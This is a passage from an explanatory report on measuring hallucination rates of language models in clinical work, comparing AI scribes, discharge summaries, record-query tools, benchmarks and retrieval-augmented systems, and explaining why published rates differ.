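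They found made-up information in 41 notes (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). Another 33 notes (9.3%) contained "accidental inclusions", which were things somebody had said but that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. One draft, for instance, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Asgari and colleagues would have counted many of these as hallucinations, and by their definition between 11.5% and 21% of notes would contain one.

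The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Nine of the 41 notes with a hallucination received a 4 or 5. One of the errors rated 4 was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

The true rate is probably higher than 11.5%. The doctors judged the drafts from memory, without checking them against a recording. They had also volunteered for the pilot, so they may have viewed the scribe more favourably than most doctors would. The published table treats a severity of 0 as "no concerns", so inventions with that rating seem not to have been counted. One error rated 0 was advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave. On the other hand, a doctor who was in the room can recognise a true statement that nobody said aloud, which someone reading a transcript cannot.

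The errors matter only if the doctor doesn't correct them. Doctors made no changes to 15% of the 960 notes for which editing data were available. Some of those drafts may have had no errors, but the study did not check.

Other evaluations of scribes give less precise results. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. None was consistently free of errors, and all six left things out. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at a medical group audited random samples of their own notes and described hallucinations as infrequent. Independent checks are difficult, according to the paper, because the models are proprietary and differ between products. This is a reason to check notes against recordings, which requires no access to the model.

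### Summaries of a hospital stay

A discharge summary draws on days or weeks of notes, so a model can get more wrong than in a note on a single visit. The medical information service epocrates reports that doctors in a Stanford pilot used text from a model's draft in 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, figures the trade publication TechTarget also reports.

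The Stanford doctors recorded inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, so their 2% is not directly comparable with the scribe's 11.5%. If "hallucination" covers any false or unsupported statement, between 20% and 22% of the drafts contained one. The doctors rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators who reviewed it decided that it posed no risk.

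*Automated generation of discharge summaries* describes a smaller test in German, in which 25 summaries had an average of 2.84 mistakes each. The patient's age was wrong in a third of the summaries. The model had to calculate it from the dates of birth and discharge, and sometimes got the subtraction wrong. The paper proposes using ordinary software to calculate the age before the model starts writing.

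### Questions put to the health record

Some hospitals now let staff ask a language model about a patient's record. Stanford built one such tool, ChatEHR, which places the record in the model's prompt and answers questions in a chat window. In the first three months after its general release, about 30% of requests were for summaries. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, checked 719 of these summaries with an automated method adapted from VeriFact and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Half of the summaries had one or none, so a minority must have had many more than the average.

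Shah and colleagues divide the 2.33 into 0.73 hallucinations, which are claims missing from the retrieved parts of the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which are claims that contradict those parts. The total is probably more reliable than the split, since VeriFact often mislabelled claims that the record didn't address. Both figures are per summary, so converting them into a share of claims would require knowing how many claims a summary contained.

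An August 2026 preprint from the Mount Sinai health system in New York evaluates a summary tool built into Epic, a widely used health record system, at seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 individual claims. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

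Physicians checked the detector on only five other summaries, containing 295 claims. They agreed with it on 96.95%, which leaves nine disagreements. If the detector was equally accurate on the rest, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were misses. This range may be too narrow, because five summaries are a small sample. Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight clinical facts "was fabricated", which goes beyond the evidence because a flag from an automated detector doesn't show that the model made something up.

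The tool read an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat each other a good deal, so it probably missed less than 94% of the information. The unread notes mainly create a risk of omissions, which the 12% figure doesn't measure. When the tool generated a summary again, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 38% of 385 pairs. Nearly all the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 46% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

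### What kinds of detail do models invent?

Asgari and colleagues sorted their 191 hallucinations into four types. The examples come from the preprint of their study.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 43% | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned |
| Negation | 30% | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot |
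| Context | 17% | A cough that began two weeks ago, when the patient had had it for more than three |
| Causality | 10% | Chest pain that was "possibly stress related", a link the doctor had not made |

Most of these would look normal in a clinic note, and so would the errors that Shah and colleagues found on manual review. Those errors mainly concerned the order of events, laboratory values and vital signs, who had done what, and the overall purpose of the care. For example, a model might describe tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

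Invented reasons are especially hard to spot because the event they explain is real. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from a simulated primary care record. The model wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". The doctor had actually increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened. A colleague who believed the summary might increase the dose again.

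AI scribes also make transcription errors. Dutch cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Any doctor would notice these errors, but it would be much easier to miss the "Advice: continue chemotherapy" that the same scribe once wrote in a cardiology note after the patient had talked about having had cancer.

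### How accurate are doctors' own notes?

Asgari and colleagues write that their best prompts achieved error rates below those of human note-takers. Their human figures come from a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, who found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. They compare all of these human errors with only the major errors in their two best experiments. The first experiment had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the second had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in another 25. With minor errors included, the first had 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, and the second had 0.1 and 2.2. These rates are still lower than the human ones, though not by much for omissions in the first experiment. The two experiments were also the best of 18, and different people had judged the human notes.

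Their own experiment with clinicians is a fairer test, because the same team assessed both kinds of notes. The clinicians wrote from transcripts, as the model did, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. With so few notes, the slight difference in hallucinations is weak evidence that the model was better.

Invented details are harder to identify when the writer is a doctor who has met the patient. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for their patients. Two senior medical students compared each summary with the section of the record that describes the hospital stay and marked 286 hallucinations, nearly three per summary. Only 15 contradicted the record, and the rest were not in that section.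 Hegselmann and colleagues stress that such statements usually shouldn't be regarded as errors, since the doctor may have taken them from another part of the record or known them without documenting them. They add that checking against one section probably inflated the count.

By the same rules, GPT-4 produced 0.45 hallucinations per summary on 20 cases without examples to imitate. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, produced 2.60 after training on the doctors' summaries, and 1.55 after training on the same summaries with the unsupported facts removed. The model seems to have learned from the doctors to add details, although it had none of their other sources. An unsupported "chest clear" counts the same whether a doctor or a model writes it, but it is far more likely to be true in a doctor's note, because the doctor probably listened to the chest.

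Direct comparisons avoid some of this difficulty by asking clinicians to rate both versions. The results are mixed:

- *Clinical Text Summarization*, a study from 2023, found that models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than human experts.
- *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5) and the scribe's clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94).
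- *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Quality was similar for adults, but the program's notes were worse for children.

The largest of the discharge summary comparisons, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, comes from a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which version a doctor had written. The median score for correctness was 5 out of 5 for both. But both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor had written it and in only 85.3% when the model had, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries outright. A median doesn't reflect the worst cases, so a model can match doctors on a typical summary and still produce more unusable ones.

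Residents at NYU Langone Health in New York tested a similar tool in Epic on 100 admissions. They edited a smaller share of the model's summaries than of those written by physicians, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The senior doctors who then reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the ones that had started as the model's drafts.

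## Why do published rates differ so much, and what do they leave out?

A hallucination rate depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the model. The table lists those choices for seven of the studies described so far.

| Study | Task | Units checked | Reference standard | Judge | Model or product | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes on mock consultations | 12,999 sentences | Transcript | Two doctors per note | GPT-4 (2023) | 1.47% |
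| Stanford pilot (epocrates) | Discharge summaries | 100 drafts | Doctors' own judgement | Doctors using the tool | Stanford's drafting tool | 2%, plus 20% with inaccuracies |
| Dehdab and colleagues | Treatment advice for sarcoma | 138 outputs | Referral letter and expert knowledge | Two specialists | GPT-4o (2024) | 3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes on clinic visits | 356 drafts | Memory of the visit | The doctor who held the visit | Ambient scribe (2024) | 11.5% |
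| Mount Sinai preprint (Yesil Science) | Summaries of hospital records | 40,452 claims | Patient's record | Automated detector | Epic's summary tool | 11.79% |
| Shah and colleagues | Summaries of hospital records | 719 summaries | Retrieved parts of the record | Automated, adapted from VeriFact | ChatEHR | 2.33 claims per summary |
| Babun and Oluş | Patients' questions about sedation | 90 answers | Reviewers' own judgement | Two reviewers | ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot (2025) | 2% or 96% |

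No two rows have the same combination of unit, reference standard and judge. The highest figure is 65 times the lowest, but the highest comes from a scale that counts an incomplete answer as a minor confabulation, and the lowest comes from a count of sentences. Comparing them doesn't establish whether chatbots invent more than note-writing software does.

### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a rate per sentence, and the scribe's 11.5% is a rate per note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

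1 − 0.9853³⁰ = 36%

The notes in that study averaged 29 sentences, so the example is realistic, but its assumption that errors occur independently is not. A hundred such notes would contain about 44 hallucinations. If these were independent, they would fall in about 36 notes, because a few notes would have two or more by chance. If every affected note had three, only about 15 notes would be affected.

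Errors clustered in at least two of the studies. One of Asgari and colleagues' experiments produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. The estimated share of faulty notes in the whole study falls from 35% to 31% if that experiment is treated separately and errors are assumed to be independent within it and within the rest. Half of ChatEHR's summaries had at most one unsupported claim, compared with the third or so expected if the claims had been scattered at random over summaries of equal length.

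Between 15% and 36% of GPT-4's notes may therefore have contained a hallucination, compared with 11.5% of the scribe's drafts. The GPT-4 study has the lowest rate in the table, but it may well have found a larger share of faulty notes than the scribe study, whose rate is eight times as high. This doesn't show that the scribe was more accurate, because the doctors who checked its drafts relied on memory, while the reviewers of GPT-4's notes had transcripts.

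Reviews sometimes use whole studies as the unit. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 32% for fabricated content, meaning that 10 of the 31 studies reviewed documented invented citations, invented clinical details or similar faults. A study that found one fabricated reference counts as much as one that found hundreds, so the figure can't be compared with any rate in the table.

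### Strict rules and hard cases

How a study treats claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts can affect the rate as much as the choice of unit. This changed the rate nearly fourfold in the Augnito study, and would change it far more for the Boston doctors' summaries. Asgari and colleagues used a strict rule and still got the lowest rate in the table, so a lenient rule would have lowered it further.

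The cases also differ in difficulty, even within one kind of task. Among the studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed, accuracy on questions about guidelines ranged from 42% to 98%. In one, models correctly answered 92% of questions worded informally, like a social media post, but only 69% of formal guideline questions. Another study compared 14 models on antibiotic prescribing. The models chose the right drug in 30% to 100% of cases and the right dose and duration in 0% to 92%, so a researcher who asks only for the drug will probably find fewer errors than one who also asks for the dose.

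Two thirds of those 31 studies used invented or curated cases, which tend to leave out the ambiguity and missing paperwork of real ones. Gorenshtein and colleagues rated 24 of the 31 at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers had chosen their cases. Such choices usually make models look better than they would on a ward, though keeping only questions that are difficult for models has the opposite effect.

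### A rate that leaves out the correct answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall built at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 short-answer questions, filtered for difficulty, in six fields including health and law. One question is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men to enter the lesser pelvis. Models answer without documents or search tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

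The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate listed in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for a revised set of questions, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

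Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, so the share among all questions is lower. Astra came second among all models for the share of questions answered correctly, and an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had already reached 68%. If Astra also answered at least 68% correctly, it answered at most 19% of all questions wrongly (59% of the remaining 32%).

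For two other models, the published scores are enough to work out the full breakdown. The test also reports a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
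|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Incorrect (share of all questions) | 22% | 5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Incorrect ÷ (correct + incorrect) | 24% | 7% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 69% | 11% |

Fable answered more questions correctly but guessed on most of those it could not answer, whereas Carbon usually declined to answer them. Carbon had the lower error rate on all three measures, but Fable's rate was about six times Carbon's by the test's formula and less than four times Carbon's among answers that were clearly right or wrong.

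The formula can also make a model look worse as it learns. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate rises to 20 ÷ 30 = 67%, although it makes the same number of mistakes. Jackson and colleagues designed the formula to measure how readily a model guesses, and it does that reasonably well. A hospital would also want to know what share of all answers are wrong and how many questions go unanswered.

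The same choice arises in clinical studies, usually on a smaller scale. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that refusals, unanswered questions and limits on text length affected 9 of their 31 studies, and they cite a case in which 8% of interactions produced no response. If a model gives 10 wrong answers to 100 questions and leaves 8 unanswered, its error rate is 10% of questions or 10.9% of answers. The two rates would be much further apart with as many unanswered questions as Carbon may have had. A model that declined every question would make no errors, and on the original test it would have come fourth out of 36 models by net score, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

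### Old models, chosen prompts and interested parties

Clinical studies take a long time to run and publish, so most of their rates describe models that developers have since replaced. Of the 31 infectious disease studies, 20 included GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do not always do better. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, though the firm had revised the questions in between. Current models probably write more faithful notes than GPT-4 did in 2023, but AA-Omniscience cannot measure that improvement because it tests recall without documents.

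The rate depends on the configuration even when one team tests one model. If the notes in all of Asgari and colleagues' experiments were of average length, GPT-4 hallucinated in about 0.4% of sentences in one of the best experiments and about 7.5% in the worst. Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one will usually report too low a rate, because the best result tends to be partly due to luck. The 17 experiments other than the worst averaged eight hallucinations per 25 notes. Even if all 17 had the same underlying rate, there would be about an even chance that at least one would produce three or fewer. A fair test of the best prompt would use new consultations.

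A model's answer to a question also depends partly on chance. Most of the infectious disease studies asked each question only once, so they could not measure how much the answers vary. Gorenshtein and colleagues add that asking only once raises concerns that researchers may have chosen the best responses to report.

The people who run a study may have a stake in the result, as Tortus AI and Augnito did. A commercial interest doesn't make a count wrong, and Asgari and colleagues included their worst experiment in the total even though it raised their published rate. But many errors are borderline, and a judge who hopes for a low rate may let more of them pass. Blinding the judges, so that they don't know who or what wrote each text, reduces this risk, but 24 of the 31 infectious disease studies did not do it.

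### What 157 studies reported

Research on RAG has the same problems. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026 of language models used in health care that retrieve documents before answering. The reviewers recorded how each study tested its system but did not pool the results, because the tasks and measures differed too much.

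| What the study reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the output | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| The same, checked by claim, sentence, citation or source | 22 of 157 (14%) |
| Whether citations and sources were correct | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (6%) |
| How well the search worked, separately from the answer | 47 of 157 (30%) |
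| A formal assessment of safety | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| Agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 that used human raters (28%) |
| Measures against bias in an LLM judge | 15 of the 41 that used one (37%) |

The first row is the most surprising. Three quarters of the studies reported no check that answers were based on the retrieved documents, even though that is the main reason to retrieve them. Most also didn't test the search separately. Without these checks, nobody can tell whether an answer was wrong because the search missed the right document or because the model didn't use it.

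The reviewers also found that studies used "grounding", "faithfulness" and "hallucination" for overlapping but different things. Some hallucination scales combine unsupported claims with false ones, omissions and misplaced confidence. Definitions of "safety" varied just as much. Of the 45 studies that assessed it, 22 mainly used a general score for safety or harm, 10 looked at specific clinical consequences such as contraindicated drugs, and 6 treated hallucination or a mismatch with the evidence as the safety problem, so their safety scores are partly hallucination rates.

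Only 17 of the 157 studies tested a system with its intended users or in clinical work, and only two of those were prospective clinical studies. The review excluded papers that reported no evaluation, and its search terms favoured papers that described their methods, so the wider literature is probably even less thorough.

Gorenshtein and colleagues planned to combine the results of the 31 studies they reviewed statistically, but didn't because the studies differed too much. Nearly every team had made up its own scale for usefulness, appropriateness or quality.

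### Harm, omissions and what readers catch

A hallucination rate counts every error equally. An invented "no foot pain" in a note about a sore throat counts as much as the invented instruction to start aspirin in one of the scribe's drafts. Counting serious errors separately helps only if studies use the same definition of serious. Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations as major, while the Davis doctors gave 22% one of the two highest harm scores. The two groups used different scales, so the gap may not reflect a difference in the software.

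Hallucination rates usually don't count omissions, although these are often more common than fabrications. Incomplete answers were a problem in 61% of the infectious disease studies, about twice the share with fabricated content. In one study of 84 cases involving blood cultures, 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'. Most errors were failures to recommend a heart ultrasound for suspected infections of the heart or blood vessels. A recommendation with that fault might contain no false sentences. A model can even lower its hallucination rate by writing less, since a shorter note contains fewer claims that could be fabricated.

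The harm also depends on whether the reader notices the error. A randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

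Three doctors scored the answers, including the reasoning and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These figures include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points.

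The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better with no advice. A tool that is wrong in half of all cases is also worse than most tools a hospital would buy. But the result undermines the common assurance that a trained doctor will catch the errors.

Experience may partly protect clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

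If trust grows with each correct output, readers may become less watchful as a tool improves. Suppose a new version of a scribe makes two errors per 100 notes where the old one made four. If doctors caught 60% of the old version's errors but catch only 20% of the new version's, 1.6 errors per 100 notes reach the record with both versions. Neither experiment varied the error rate, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

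### When can two rates be compared?

Before comparing a rate with one from another study, a reader needs to know at least the following:

- the task, where the cases came from, and whether the researchers filtered them for difficulty
- the exact model or product, the date and the prompt, and how many configurations the researchers tried
- the raw numbers of errors, units and texts, and the share of texts with at least one error
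- the reference standard, and whether a claim that it doesn't address counts as an error
- the number of refusals, and whether the denominator includes them
- who or what judged the texts, whether they were blinded, and how well they agreed
- for an automated judge, its sensitivity and specificity against human labels
- omissions and serious errors, counted separately
- who funded the study and who built the product

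The share of texts with an error belongs on the list because errors cluster in some texts, so the share can't be calculated from the totals. For retrieval systems, the scoping review adds the version of the document collection, how the software divides documents into passages, and the search settings. Without these details, a reader may attribute a difference to the model when it comes from the documents.

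Comparisons within one study avoid many of these problems. If the same judges apply the same rule to notes that two systems wrote from the same consultations, a strict rule raises both rates and an easy set of cases lowers both. An imperfect judge also does less damage. By the formula for judge errors given earlier,

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a new prompt cuts the true rate from 4% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 8.4% to 6.7%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the drop of 1.7 percentage points is close to the true drop of 2. The relative reduction is less reliable, because a true reduction of 50% is measured as 20%.

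This works only if the judge is equally accurate on both systems' texts, and Fiedler's biology test shows that this is not guaranteed. The comparison is also unfair if one system writes much shorter notes, or if the researchers try eighteen prompts on their own system and one on its rival. Even a fair comparison on mock consultations shows only which system invents less on those cases. The number of errors either system makes in a busy clinic could be quite different from its number in the test.

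## Does giving a model guidelines or records lower the rate?

A model usually hallucinates less when its prompt includes the right guideline than when it answers without one. In one comparison of five models, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. There is less evidence on patient records, and it is less encouraging. Even a good system can fail when its search returns the wrong passages.

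### What happens between question and answer

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, published all the parts of a retrieval system that answers questions about mouth cancer from a 156-page German guideline. It works in six steps:

1. Software extracts the text from the PDF and splits it into passages of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 64 tokens, so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.
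2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A second index records which words each passage contains.
3. The system searches both indexes for passages that resemble the question, one by meaning and the other by wording.
4. It merges the two lists of results. Another model then reads the top 20 passages alongside the question and ranks them again.
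5. The system adds the five best passages to the prompt.
6. The language model writes the answer.

A search by meaning can match "cancer of the tongue" with "lingual carcinoma", while a search by wording is better at finding an exact drug name. The merging in step 4 uses a passage's position in both lists:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by wording)

A passage ranked fourth by both meaning and wording scores 0.0313. That places it above a passage ranked first by meaning but tenth by wording, which scores 0.0307.

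Any of the steps can introduce an error. Splitting a document into passages can separate a recommendation from its conditions or its grade. In an experiment in *RAG in clinical practice* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one passage from a European heart guideline began with the last word of a recommendation and its grade, but the rest of the recommendation was missing. More recommendations followed, with their grades on separate lines, so a model could easily have matched grades to the wrong recommendations.

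The index may contain outdated documents, or good ones in a form that is hard to search. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* describes a system that retrieves past doctor-patient conversations. Organising the collection around titles mattered more than a complex search method, and chaining several retrieval stages added noise.

Searches also work less well when the question and the document use different words. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, gave GPT-4o a searchable collection of American neurology guidelines. The model answered 92% of factual questions correctly but only 82% of questions about a hypothetical patient, probably because a case history shares fewer words with a guideline than a factual question does.

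Finally, the model can misuse the right passage. One system in the neurology study found the right guideline but didn't mention that the treatment it recommended was off-label (not officially approved for that use). *CARE-RAG* tested models on guidelines for written exposure therapy, a psychological treatment, and found errors even when the prompt contained the authoritative passages. According to *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, an answer made up of true statements can still mislead a patient by taking facts out of context or omitting an important source.

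### Five models with and without the guideline

Vollmer and colleagues asked five models the same 50 questions with and without the guideline, so each model served as its own control. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different developer, compared every answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It flagged a hallucination if the answer contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or contained made-up specifics. It also scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

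| Model | Hallucinations without guideline | With guideline | Accuracy without guideline | With guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |

Without the guideline, 106 of 250 answers contained a hallucination, compared with 10 of 250 with it. The rate fell sharply for every model. Accuracy clearly improved only for the three weaker models, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance. These two stronger models also had less room to improve on a five-point scale.

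The researchers repeated the test on 25 more questions about the same guideline, and the hallucination rate fell from 32% to 1%. This time DeepSeek gained as much accuracy as Mistral (1.24 points), so retrieval may not mainly help weak models. On 20 questions about a second guideline, which covers jaw damage from drugs that slow bone loss, the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 4%.

Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate per word, the shorter length alone would have reduced the rate from 42% to about 26%. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the fall in the rate, and the guideline is the obvious cause of the rest.

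The size of the fall is less certain because it depends on who judged the answers. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 chatbot with access to the guideline, but in only 1.3% of answers from Mistral without it. Claude later flagged 36% of Mistral's unaided answers, using a very similar definition. When the surgeons rated the answers for the paired comparison, they flagged 16.5%, close to Claude's 18.2%, so they had probably missed many errors in the earlier round.

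The surgeons weren't supposed to know which answers came from a model with the guideline. The researchers removed all citations, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Claude may have detected the same signs and shared the surgeons' expectations, so its agreement with them doesn't show that it was neutral.

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this and put most weight on two measures that need no judge. The search found 92% of the guideline sections that the researchers had matched to the questions. Citation groundedness, which measures whether a citation points to the retrieved text, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. But a model can't cite passages it wasn't given, so the rise doesn't show that the models invented less when they had them.

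Every question in this benchmark had its answer in the guideline, which is the best case for retrieval. The reference answers came from the same guideline, so some of the 42% may be advice that another country's guideline supports. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a tenfold drop.

Models may already know much of what a guideline contains. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested eight models without retrieval on 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The models recognised 71% to 90% of the recommendations when a conversation contained them, but followed only 22% to 63% when they had to continue a conversation. Recognising advice is easier than recalling it, and a retrieved passage removes the need to recall it. The passage will help less if the models struggle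 to apply the advice to a patient.

### Choosing which websites to search

The neurology study also tested one model, GPT-4o, with and without the guidelines. Without them, it answered 60% of the 130 questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and the rest of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete. With them, it answered 87% correctly and 4% wrongly. The share of answers with a fabricated source fell from 42% to 14%.

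Many doctors use chatbots that search the web instead of a collection chosen by their hospital. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), Masanneck's group asked three versions of Perplexity, an AI search service, the same 130 questions. They asked each question four times with Perplexity searching the open web and four times with a whitelist that limited the search to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals.

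| Version | Correct answers, open web | Correct answers, whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which searches only medical literature, answered 82% correctly. A simple setting was therefore enough for a general search tool to do at least as well as a specialised one on these questions.

These rates measure correct answers, not hallucinations. In the two stronger versions, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so their improvement came almost entirely from answers that would otherwise have been incomplete or slightly inaccurate. In Sonar, the weakest version, wrong answers fell by about a third.

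When Sonar searched the open web, its odds of a higher rating were half as great if its answer cited a blog, news site or general health portal. Poor sources may have caused the errors, but Sonar may also have cited them because the relevant guideline was hard to find. The questions came from guidelines on the whitelisted sites, so the study doesn't show how well a whitelist works when the answer is elsewhere.

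### Raw notes and structured records

Hospital records are harder to use than guidelines because the same fact may appear in dozens of notes, some of them out of date, and the right drug for a patient may change within days. In one preprint, researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 invented patients, running every case three times under four conditions. Retrieval seemed to make the results much worse.

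| Condition | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 5.0% |
| Retrieval from raw clinical text | 43.6% |
| Structured records, one model call | 8.4% |
| Structured records, several steps with verification | 21.1% |

Software made the structured records by compiling data from health records, wearable devices, genetic tests and imaging reports into machine-readable entries that included each fact's source.

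The rate of unsupported claims was 8.4% with structured records (confidence interval 6.7% to 10.3%) and 5.0% for the baseline model without retrieval (3.8% to 6.4%). The rate was therefore 68% higher with structured records, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In the abstract, however, the researchers describe 8.4% as a 40% reduction from the baseline. They probably calculated the change in the wrong direction, since the baseline rate was 40% lower than the rate with structured records.

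The rate could have risen from 5.0% to 43.6% because the model made more claims about the patient, even if it was no more likely to invent each one. Without a patient's notes, a model can give general advice, such as "monitor kidney function", which is hard to fault. With the notes, it can write about dates, doses and test results, all of which a checker can fault. Suppose 45% of a model's claims about a patient lack support with or without the notes, while its general advice always passes. The overall rate would be 5% if one claim in nine were about the patient, and about 44% if nearly all were.

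To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to count claims about the patient separately under each condition. Either way, a tool with this rate would be little use on a ward, because a doctor would have to check every claim it made.

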